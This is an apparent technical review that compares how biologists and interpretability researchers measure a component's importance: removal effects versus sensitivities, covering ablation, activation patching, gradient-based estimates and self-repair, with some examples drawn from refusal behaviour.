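Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis directly on a new set of networks. Harnqvist, Grace and Jeffares (2021), in *Variables Influencing Differences in Sequence Conservation in the Fission Yeast Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, cite dynamical influence as one of the strongest known correlates of evolutionary rate, but their own analysis used simpler measures of a protein's position in its network. Their results do help put the modest correlations in context, since none of the 170 variables they examined explained more than 1.3% of the variation in how well genes were conserved.

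Mannakee and Gutenkunst also contributed to a smaller study, published the year before their paper. *Characterizing selective pressures on the pathway for de novo biosynthesis of pyrimidines* (Hermansen and colleagues, 2015) modelled how yeast makes some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The sensitivities of the pathway's output to its rate constants ranged from about 1 down to less than 0.0001. More influential enzymes tended to have evolved more slowly (correlation −0.485), but the study compared only nine enzyme activities, and the result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

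The main exception was the enzyme URA6, which was among the most influential in the model but had not evolved especially slowly. Hermansen and colleagues suspected that the model overestimated its influence, because yeast has another way of making the molecule that URA6 works on. When they kept only the six core activities, the correlation strengthened to −0.841 (p = 0.036). This result would be more convincing if they had chosen that subset before seeing which enzyme didn't fit the pattern, but they appear not to have.

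Invergo, Montanucci and Bertranpetit, in *Dynamic sensitivity and nonlinear interactions influence the system-level evolutionary patterns* (2015), found the reverse in the light-detecting network of mammals, where the proteins with the most influence on the network's behaviour were under relatively relaxed evolutionary constraint. Mannakee and Gutenkunst found one of their two positive correlations in the same system, so that exception is unlikely to be an artefact of their method.

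In the broadest related test, *Yeast metabolic innovations emerged via expanded metabolic network and gene positive selection* (2021), Lu, Li and colleagues built metabolic models for 14 yeast species and calculated how much a change in each enzyme's activity would alter the growth rate. Enzymes with high control over growth had a significantly lower dN/dS, which supports sensitivity as a predictor of evolution. Essential genes also had a significantly lower dN/dS in all five species for which Lu and colleagues had knockout data, but they did not test whether sensitivity predicted evolution better than knockout did.

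Sensitivity may also predict evolution less well over long periods, because mutations in an enzyme with little control do little harm and can accumulate. In the example, the third enzyme could lose half its activity while reducing the flux by only 1%, then lose half of what remained, and so on until it became a bottleneck itself. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* (2016) concludes that rate-limiting steps are not stable in evolution. Hermansen and colleagues therefore expected control of a pathway to shift between enzymes over time, changing which enzymes natural selection conserves most strongly.

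### Partial and complete loss in the laboratory

All these sensitivities come from models, but experimenters can also reduce a gene's activity directly, which is called a knockdown. CRISPR interference, a common technique in bacteria, uses a disabled version of the gene-cutting protein Cas9 that binds to a chosen gene and hinders the cell from reading it. A short guide RNA directs Cas9 to the gene, and researchers can weaken the effect by introducing mismatches between the guide and the gene. With a series of guides, they can produce strains that have progressively less of the protein that the gene encodes.

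Partly knocking down essential genes reveals large differences between them that a knockout would hide. *A High-Efficacy CRISPR Interference System for Gene Function Discovery in Zymomonas mobilis* (2020) explains that essential genes all have zero fitness at full knockdown but a wide range of fitness values at intermediate levels, depending on what each gene's product does.

*Morphological and Transcriptional Responses to CRISPRi Knockdown of Essential Genes* (Silvis et al., 2021) measured the growth of *E. coli* strains with only a slight knockdown of a target gene. Growth was significantly worse than normal in 152 of the 282 strains (54%) whose target was essential, but in only 13 of the 187 strains (7%) whose target was non-essential.

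This is evidence that the two kinds of importance are related. A slight reduction was about eight times as likely to do harm if losing the whole gene would have been fatal. Some association is almost inevitable, because a cell that can lose a gene without harm will seldom be harmed by a slight reduction in that gene's activity. The observed association is compatible with Mannakee and Gutenkunst's wide intervals, and nearly half of the essential-gene strains still had no clear defect. Some of the differences between strains may come from the technique, since a "slight" knockdown does not necessarily remove the same share of every protein.

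*A genome‐scale yeast library with inducible expression of individual genes* (2021) reports that yeast copes better with reduced expression of an essential gene if the gene's normal expression is low. The same pattern appeared in an older collection of 842 yeast strains, each with a disrupted control region in one essential gene. This may partly explain why abundant proteins evolve slowly.

*A simplified strategy for titrating gene expression reveals new relationships* (2020) reports that the curve relating a protein's amount to a cell's growth is often nonlinear and sometimes changes direction, so a cell may grow best with an intermediate amount. The curve also depends on the environment and on the cell's other genes. Large genetic screens usually test one perturbation per gene, often a complete knockout, which is not enough to show the curve's shape.

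Losing a gene completely sometimes has a milder effect than losing part of its activity, because cells can respond to a missing gene by increasing the activity of a related one. Biologists call this genetic compensation. The review *Genetic compensation* (2017) gives the example of mice that lack *Rpl22*, a gene for part of the cell's protein-making machinery, but still make proteins normally. The RPL22 protein usually suppresses a closely related gene, and in its absence that gene becomes more active and takes over.

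In that example, the lack of the protein triggers the response, so a knockdown might trigger it too. In other cases only a mutation in the gene triggers it, perhaps because the cell reacts to the damaged DNA or to the faulty messenger RNA copied from it. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (2018) describes zebrafish with a mutation in *actc1b*, a gene for the muscle protein actin. The mutant fish increased the activity of a second actin gene and avoided the muscle damage. When the researchers left *actc1b* intact but blocked production of its protein, the fish did not compensate, so the knockdown was more harmful than the mutation.

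A knockdown can also look worse than a knockout because it accidentally affects other genes. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024) reports that knocking down the gene *pkm* in fruit flies halted development, but deleting it did not. To find out why, the researchers applied the knockdown to flies that already lacked a working copy of *pkm*. If the mutants had been compensating for the missing gene, the knockdown should have done no harm, because there was nothing left for it to reduce. If the knockdown was affecting other genes, it should still have halted development. The researchers concluded that these off-target effects, rather than compensation, may explain the knockdown's apparent severity.

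## How are removal effects and sensitivities measured in a network?

An experimenter can reduce activity in a neural network by an exact amount, which biologists find hard to do with a gene, because every weight and activation is a number the experimenter can read and overwrite. Defining what it means for part of a network to be absent is harder. A deleted gene makes no protein, but an attention head normally adds something to the residual stream on every text, so an experimenter who ablates the head has to decide what to put there instead. There is no standard choice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) describes many variants of this popular technique and little consensus on how to apply it.

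### What to put in a component's place

The removal effect of a component $A$ is

$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(M^{\setminus A}) - \mathcal{P}(M)$$

where $M$ is the intact model, $M^{\setminus A}$ is the model with the component ablated, and $\mathcal{P}$ measures how badly a model does, averaged over many texts.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. But zero has no special meaning for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A head may add nearly the same numbers on every text, and later components may depend on that constant. Zeroing the head then removes the constant as well as what the head contributed about this particular text. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a practical consequence. A model cut down to the parts needed for one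 task had to keep more components if the rest were zeroed than if they were replaced with averages.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts, so the component still contributes to the network but its contribution no longer depends on the text. The average can still be a value the component never produces on real text. If a head outputs +1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, its average over a roughly equal mix is near zero.

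Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the component's output with its output on another text, chosen at random. The replacement is a value the component does produce, but it carries information about the wrong text.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance: deletion, which removes the information the component carried, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Consider a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the best the classifier can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, which reflects the component's importance. If the experimenter instead copies in the component's output for the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the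 wrong label, and spoofing makes the loss infinite.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_A(x,a)\big)$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on text $x$ when the component's value is fixed at $a$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Gradient descent finds the best constant, usually starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less damage, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and cannot do better on average than the best constant in the mixture.

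They compared these methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This inserts relatively little misleading information because most of the text stays the same.

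| Replacement | Average removal effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.041 | 0.83 |
| Resample | 0.056 | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual | 0.030 | 1 |

For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% of the effect under zero ablation, so most of the zero-ablation effect was harm caused by the inserted zero itself. The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important, since the correlation between the two methods' effects was 0.59, low enough that many components could rank differently.

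Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may have no neutral constant for a component that always carries strong and exact information. The search may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the model did not previously rely on for the task, which would make the component look less necessary than it is. This would mislead an auditor who wants to know what refusal depends on in normal use.

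The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 27% to 73%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. They warn that yes-or-no measures such as accuracy can miss a component that contributes a lot but does not change the answer on its own. A count of refusals can miss such a component for the same reason.

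### Patching in both directions

Activation patching is more selective than ablation because the experimenter chooses the text that the replacement activation comes from. One of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying a component's activation from one prompt to the other changes the answer between "Rome" and "Paris", that component deals with the landmark. Copying has no effect for components that do the same work on both prompts, such as registering that the answer is a place. If the second prompt were an Italian version of the first, patching would instead identify components that represent the language.

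In a study of refusal, patching between a request to rob a bank and a request to open a bank account can only find components whose activations differ between the two requests.

Activations can be copied in either direction between the two runs. Noising copies an activation from the run that does not show the behaviour (the corrupted run) into the run that does (the clean run). If the behaviour then fails, the original activation was necessary. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and is the usual test of sufficiency.

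In the earlier example of two attention heads, denoising either one was enough to make the model refuse, so denoising identifies both. Noising either one only lowers the refusal score on the harmful request from 6 to 2. Because the model still refuses, noising would miss both heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate, a circuit that is on if at least one of its inputs is on. With an AND gate, which needs both inputs, the results are reversed. Noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising one input doesn't restore it while the other is corrupted. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss whole groups of components, and which ones depends on how the network is wired.

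A component can also pass the sufficiency test just because it comes late. In another of their invented examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution, while denoising only the head doesn't restore it. By the same logic, the residual stream after the last layer is sufficient for any behaviour, but this doesn't show where the model computes that behaviour.

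Joshi and colleagues endorse patching in both directions as a practical step, because when one set of components changes the behaviour, other sets may be able to change it too.

Suitable pairs of prompts can be hard to find. They are easier to find for reward models, which score answers during training on human feedback, because the training data already pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these models, uses such pairs for noising and denoising, and uses zero ablation only when no pair exists.

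### Measuring the effect of a small change

To measure sensitivity, the experimenter has to decide what counts as a small change, though not what absence means. That decision matters more than it may seem.

As an invented example, take a model with just two weights, $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 3$. On a certain harmful request their inputs are 10 and 1, so the model computes a score $s = 10w_1 + w_2 = 4$. It refuses with probability

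$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-2)}} = 0.88$$

and its loss, $-\ln p$, is 0.13.

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Ignoring signs, the slopes are 1.19 for $w_1$ and 0.12 for $w_2$. If we raise each weight by 0.01, the change in $w_1$ therefore reduces the loss ten times as much. For a component with many weights, researchers use the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes:

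$$\|\nabla_A L\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i\in A}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right)^2}$$

Sensitivities take little computation to measure. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the model. A backward pass then works back from the loss to the input and computes the slope for every weight and activation at once, using roughly twice the computation of a forward pass.

Training pushes weights towards a point where the average slope is zero, so the gradient norm would make a fully trained network look insensitive everywhere on its own training data. Individual texts still have slopes, but these cancel out in the average because some texts pull a weight up and others pull it down. Experimenters can avoid this by measuring the slopes on a different kind of text, such as harmful requests, or by using a measure in which the slopes cannot cancel.

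One alternative is to add small random numbers to a component's weights many times and average the change in loss. Upward and downward changes are equally likely, so the effect of the slope averages out. What remains depends on curvature, or how quickly the slope itself changes. If the random numbers have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average rise in loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\sum_{i\in A} h_{ii}, \qquad h_{ii}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

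In the example, the curvature is 10.5 for $w_1$ and 0.105 for $w_2$, so the same small amount of noise does 100 times as much harm in $w_1$ as in $w_2$. An experimenter might instead scale the noise to each weight, say with a standard deviation of 1% of its value. The noise in $w_2$ is then 30 times as large as the noise in $w_1$ and does nine times as much harm. Both are reasonable ways to "perturb each weight slightly", but they rank the two weights in opposite orders.

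The curvatures $h_{ii}$ are the diagonal of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. The other entries describe how changing one weight alters the slope for another. For a model with eight billion weights, the full table would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers usually use only the diagonal or estimates.

Fisher information measures how strongly the model's whole output distribution responds to a small change, whether the change makes the predictions better or worse:

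$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

To estimate a weight's Fisher information $F_i$, the experimenter runs the model on a text $x$, draws a next token $y$ from the model's own probabilities, and squares the slope of that token's log-probability with respect to the weight. The estimate is the average of these squares over many draws. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling out. The method doesn't need correct answers, because the tokens are drawn from the model's own probabilities. If the weight changes by a small amount $\delta$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs is about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i\delta^2$.

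In the two-weight example, the Fisher information equals the curvature. In a large network the two can differ, but they tend to be close when the model's predictions match the data well. A common shortcut, the "empirical" Fisher, squares the slopes for the tokens that came next in the data, which avoids drawing tokens from the model's predictions. This gives a different quantity from the Fisher information and can be misleading where the model predicts badly.

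Like removal effects, all these measures depend on the texts used to compute them. For example, a weight could have high Fisher information on harmful requests and almost none on recipes.

### Estimating a removal from a slope

Testing every component by ablation takes at least one run per component. This was already too slow for the small networks of the 1980s, so researchers began to estimate removal effects from gradients instead.

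Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), wanted to trim unnecessary units from a network. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To estimate this, they imagined a gate $\alpha$ on the unit's output, where 1 leaves the output alone and 0 shuts it off. The true relevance compares the error at 0 and at 1. Their estimate used only the slope at 1 and assumed that the error would keep changing at that rate:

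$$\rho = E_{\alpha=0} - E_{\alpha=1} \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1}$$

One backward pass on each training example gives this slope for every unit.

In one test, a network had four inputs but needed only one of them. The true relevance of that input was 5.36, and the estimate was 0.46. For the other three inputs, the true relevance and the estimate were both close to zero. The estimate identified the right input but was less than a tenth of the true value.

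Mozer and Smolensky also found a case where the estimate ranked two units in the wrong order. One unit handled a rule that covered 15 cases, and the other handled a single exception. With the usual squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. This happened because the slope of squared error shrinks as the error shrinks, and the network had learned the rule's cases most accurately. They fixed this by using the absolute error for this calculation, which gave 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

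Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), dealt with the vanishing slopes differently. They approximated the error near the trained weights with a Taylor series. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta_i$, the error changes by

$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for weight $i$. After training, the slopes are about zero and the first sum disappears. Le Cun and colleagues then ignored the interactions between weights in the last sum. Deleting a weight means changing it by $-w$, so the predicted rise in error is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, which they called the weight's saliency. The curvatures cost about as much to compute as the gradient.

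"Optimal Brain Damage" estimated how much deleting each weight would raise the error, which it called the weight's saliency, and tested these estimates on a network of 2,578 weights that reads handwritten digits. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency did much less harm than deleting the smallest weights. The predicted error matched the actual error until about 800 weights, or 30%, had been deleted. After that the prediction was too low, partly because it ignored interactions between weights.

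Interactions between weights can make the method's predictions badly wrong. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)^2$ and both weights equal 1. Deleting either one raises the loss by 0.5, so the method predicts a rise of 1 for deleting both, but the loss doesn't change. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor called Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticised the method for ignoring these interactions. It also warned that deleting the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones, since a small weight can be necessary for a low error.

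The gate reappeared in Lee, Ajanthan and Torr's *SNIP* (2018), a method for pruning a network before training, when the slopes are still large. They put a gate $c$ on each weight. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the gate is the weight multiplied by its ordinary slope, so the score is

$$\left|\frac{\partial L(cw)}{\partial c}\right|_{c=1} = \left|w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

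The scores are also divided by their sum, which does not affect their order. Computing them takes one forward and one backward pass, instead of the millions of runs needed to delete each weight in turn. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applied the same score to trained image networks to find the weights responsible for a chosen feature.

Attribution patching extends the idea from deletion to activation patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, multiplied the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the slope of the output measure:

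$$\hat{I} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position in a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimated that the method reduces computation about 30,000-fold. He found the estimate decent for single heads but bad for the whole residual stream, where the change is too large for a linear approximation to be accurate.

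Nanda took the slope in the corrupted run, so his formula estimates the effect of denoising, which measures sufficiency. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, took the slope in the clean run, which estimates the effect of noising and so measures necessity. They trace the underlying approximation to work from 2016 and 2017. Their main concern was that the estimate can be close to zero for a component that matters. This can happen when an attention head's response is flat at its current setting, or when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. They reduced both errors with some extra computation and advised researchers to confirm the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections between components as well.

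A flat response defeats any method that uses the slope at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, yet setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole route from a baseline $x'$ to the actual value:

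$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so their product is 1, the correct answer. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it for a network's inputs, but the same calculation works for activations or weights.

When several inputs move together, integrated gradients assign each input a share of the total change, and the shares add up to that total. These shares can differ from the effects of removing each input separately. For the two-weight model, setting both weights to zero raises the loss by 2.0, and integrated gradients assign 0.5 of this to $w_1$ and 1.5 to $w_2$. Deleting only $w_1$ raises the loss by 0.19, and deleting only $w_2$ raises it by 1.19.

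### "Gradient-based" means two different things

Some gradient-based scores use the slope alone, and others multiply it by the size of a change. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call these local and global attribution. They illustrate the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the money invested and one that returns 10 times. The second has the steeper slope, but if someone puts €1,000 into the first and €20 into the second, the first contributes €1,050 to the final sum and the second only €200. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) draws the same distinction and recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately.

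Ancona and colleagues also show that the effect of setting an input to zero is exactly the input multiplied by its average slope on the way there. The same is true of a weight:

$$L(0) - L(w) = -w\int_0^1 L'(tw)\,dt$$

A removal effect is therefore a slope multiplied by the size of the change. The product $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ approximates it by assuming that the slope at the weight's current value stays the same all the way to zero. The slope alone does not estimate the removal effect, however accurately it is measured, because it leaves out the size of the change.

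The two-weight model shows how much this matters:

| Quantity | $w_1 = 0.1$ | $w_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Curvature, $h$ | 10.5 | 0.105 |
| Weight × slope | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Weight × slope + $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Actual rise in loss after deletion | 0.19 | 1.19 |

$w_1$ is ten times as important as $w_2$ when measured by slope, but $w_2$ is three times as important as $w_1$ when measured by weight times slope. Multiplying curvature by the square of the weight reverses the ranking in the same way. The two estimates of the effect of deletion are successive terms of the same Taylor series, and adding them gives totals closer to the true values, though the total for $w_2$ is still 30% too low.

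The names of these methods can be confusing. Lee and colleagues call their score "connection sensitivity", although they introduce it as an approximation to the effect of removing a connection. They warn against confusing it with the ordinary gradient, which measures the effect of adding a fixed amount to a weight. Their score measures the effect of multiplying the weight by a factor slightly below 1, so it can also be used as a measure of sensitivity to percentage changes.

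Mannakee and Gutenkunst's measure for proteins, dynamical influence, multiplies each slope by the rate constant to give the sensitivity to a percentage change. Its closest counterpart in a neural network is the weight times its slope. The advantage of using percentage changes is that they do not depend on the units of measurement. In many networks, for example, multiplying the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling changes the slopes tenfold but does not affect the product of each weight and its slope.

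For fine-tuning, however, the slope alone may be more relevant. A basic training step is proportional to the slope, whatever the weight's size, so a small weight can easily change by a large percentage. A test of the biological argument on a neural network has to use one of the two versions, and they may give opposite answers.

In the table below, a run is one forward pass, and a gradient is one forward and one backward pass. The counts are for one text or pair of texts, and in practice researchers average over many.

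| Measure | What changes | By how much | Readout | Cost | Sense of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Component's output | To zero | Change in loss or behaviour | One run per component | Necessity |
| Mean ablation | Component's output | To its average | Same | One run per component, plus runs to find the average | Necessity |
| Resample ablation | Component's output | To its value on a random text | Same | One run per component and random text | Necessity |
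| Optimal ablation | Component's output | To the least harmful constant | Same | A training run per component | Necessity, with least spoofing |
| Noising | Activation in the clean run | To its corrupted value | Whether the behaviour fails | One run per component | Necessity |
| Denoising | Activation in the corrupted run | To its clean value | Whether the behaviour returns | One run per component | Sufficiency |
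| Gradient norm | Weights or activations | Vanishingly small amount | Slope of the loss | One gradient for all | Sensitivity |
| Random perturbation | Weights | Small random amounts | Average change in loss | Many runs per component | Sensitivity |
| Hessian diagonal | Weights | Vanishingly small amount | Curvature of the loss | About one gradient for all | Sensitivity |
| Fisher information | Weights | Vanishingly small amount | Change in output probabilities | One gradient per sampled token, for all | Sensitivity |
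| Mozer and Smolensky's relevance | Gate on a unit | From 1 to 0, extrapolated | Estimated rise in error | One gradient for all | Necessity, estimated |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Weight | To zero, extrapolated | $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ | About two gradients for all | Necessity, estimated |
| SNIP | Gate on a weight | From 1 to 0, extrapolated | Size of weight × slope | One gradient for all | Necessity, estimated; or sensitivity to percentage changes |
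| Attribution patching | Activation | To its value in the other run, extrapolated | Estimated patching effect | Two runs and one backward pass for all | Necessity or sufficiency, estimated |
| Integrated gradients | Inputs, activations or weights | From a baseline to the actual value | Share of the total change | 20–300 gradients for all | Contribution relative to the baseline |

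## Why can a necessary part be insensitive, and a sensitive part unnecessary?

A removal effect depends on everything that happens between a component's normal strength and zero. A sensitivity depends only on what happens close to normal strength. To compare them, put a dial on the component, like Mozer and Smolensky's gate, and multiply its output by the dial's setting $g$, from 1 (normal) to 0 (absent). If $B(g)$ is how well the behaviour works at each setting, then turning the dial all the way down costs

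$$B(1)-B(0)=\int_0^1 B'(g)\,dg$$

The left side is the removal effect. The sensitivity to a small percentage change is $B'(1)$, the slope at the normal setting.

As with deleting a single weight, the removal effect depends on the average slope along the way. Here it equals that average, because the dial moves a distance of exactly 1. A removal effect and a sensitivity are therefore related like a car's average speed over an hour and its speed at the end of that hour. The two speeds are equal if the car's speed never changes, but otherwise one can be high and the other low.

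### How the slope can vary along the way

The table shows how much of a behaviour remains at different settings in four invented cases.

| Case | $g=1$ | $g=0.9$ | $g=0.5$ | $g=0.1$ | $g=0$ | Slope at $g=1$ | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $g$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturation, $\tanh(5g)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| Trained minimum, $1-(1-g)^2$ | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
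| Backup below half strength | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

**Saturation** means that the output has flattened out, so slightly more or less of the component makes almost no difference. Attention heads often saturate. A head gives each token a score and converts the scores into shares of its attention, much as the model converts logits into probabilities. Suppose two tokens compete, and one component makes the correct token's score 10 higher than the other's. The correct token then gets 99.995% of the attention. If we turn the component down by multiplying it by $g$, where $g = 1$ is full strength, the gap between the two shares is $\tanh(5g)$.

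With the component at half strength, the gap shrinks by only 1.3%. At a tenth of normal strength it shrinks by more than half, and without the component the head no longer distinguishes the two tokens. The component is necessary but almost insensitive to small changes in its strength, like the third enzyme in the earlier chain. Extrapolating from the slope at $g=1$ would predict a removal effect of 0.0009 instead of 1. Kramár and colleagues handle this case by recalculating the attention shares exactly and using gradients only for the steps after that.

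**A trained minimum** has an average slope of exactly zero for a different reason, which is that the slopes for individual texts cancel. Take a weight $w$ and two training texts, with losses of $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-4)^2$. Training settles on $w=3$, where the average loss is lowest and the two slopes are 1 and −1. Setting the weight to zero still raises the average loss from 0.5 to 5. This rise of 4.5 equals $\tfrac12hw^2$, the formula used in "Optimal Brain Damage", where $h$ is the curvature of the loss, here 1.

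Curvature is more informative than slope, which is zero for every weight, but curvature alone doesn't determine how much removing a weight would raise the loss. If a second weight had the same curvature but training had left it at 0.1, removing it would raise the loss by only 0.005, which is 900 times less than removing the first. Yet the same small amount of noise would raise the loss equally in either weight.

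**A backup** can make a sensitive component unnecessary. In the last row of the table, a second component does nothing until the main one falls below half strength, and then makes up for more and more of the loss. Near $g=1$, the behaviour is as sensitive to the main component as in the straight-line case. But removing the main component completely leaves the behaviour unchanged. As the component is reduced to zero, the behaviour falls to half and then recovers, so the positive and negative slopes cancel in the integral. Halving the component's output therefore does more harm than deleting it, as biologists sometimes find with genes. An auditor who tested only complete removal would call the component unnecessary, even though fine-tuning that weakened it slightly would immediately weaken the behaviour.

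### Two components at once

Removal effects and slopes can also both be misleadingly small when two components do the same job. Suppose the behaviour is $\tanh(5g_1+5g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the dials for the two components. Removing either component lowers the behaviour by only 0.00009, and the slopes are about 0.00000004, but removing both reduces it to zero. Duplicate genes can mask each other's importance in the same way.

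If two components each have a dial that runs from intact to removed, the network's possible states form a square. Experimenters measure sensitivity at the corner where both components are intact. Removing one component at a time gives the two neighbouring corners. Neither method tests the opposite corner, where both are missing. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a case in trained networks where removing components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from the individual results.

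Sometimes one component feeds another, so changing the first also changes the second, and single interventions test more combinations of their values. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out, for idealised pairs, which interactions an experimenter can still miss when patching one component at a time. If the connection between the two is a straight-line function, the experimenter can miss even a simple product of their outputs. If it is a normalisation step, which rescales its input to a standard size, the experimenter can miss only polynomial terms of degree five or higher. If it is softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares, the experimenter can't miss any polynomial term.

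### Cancellation and unnatural values

Both measures can miss a component when its effects are averaged over texts. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes attention heads that support the right answer in one task and work against it in another. If a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit in half of the test prompts and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average slope and average removal effect are both zero. Averaging the absolute values of the effects avoids this.

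When a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, a gradient-based estimate is unreliable because it is a small difference between two large, imprecise numbers. Kramár and colleagues address this by repeating the backward pass with parts of it randomly switched off, so that the two effects no longer cancel as closely.

Setting $g=0$ may also push a component far outside its normal range. Suppose a neuron's output is 12 on true statements and 8 on false ones. On a true statement, only values of $g$ between 0.67 and 1 give outputs within that range. The removal effect also includes the slopes at all lower values of $g$, so the neuron could look necessary just because later components cannot handle an output of 2 or 0.

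Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure any replacement value as a dose of the component's own signal, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value it takes on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint between them. For this neuron the midpoint is 10, and a false statement puts it 2 below that. Zero ablation on a true statement puts it 10 below the midpoint, which is a dose of −5. Li and Janson call this spoofing, since it inserts five times the normal signal for "false". Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be large for a pair of statements whose normal values differ little.

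### Self-repair

The backup in the table was invented, but something similar happens in real language models. When a component is ablated, later components can compensate for it within the same run, without retraining, which is called self-repair.

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Three attention heads, known as name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the end of the sentence. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. When they removed all three name movers, the difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57.

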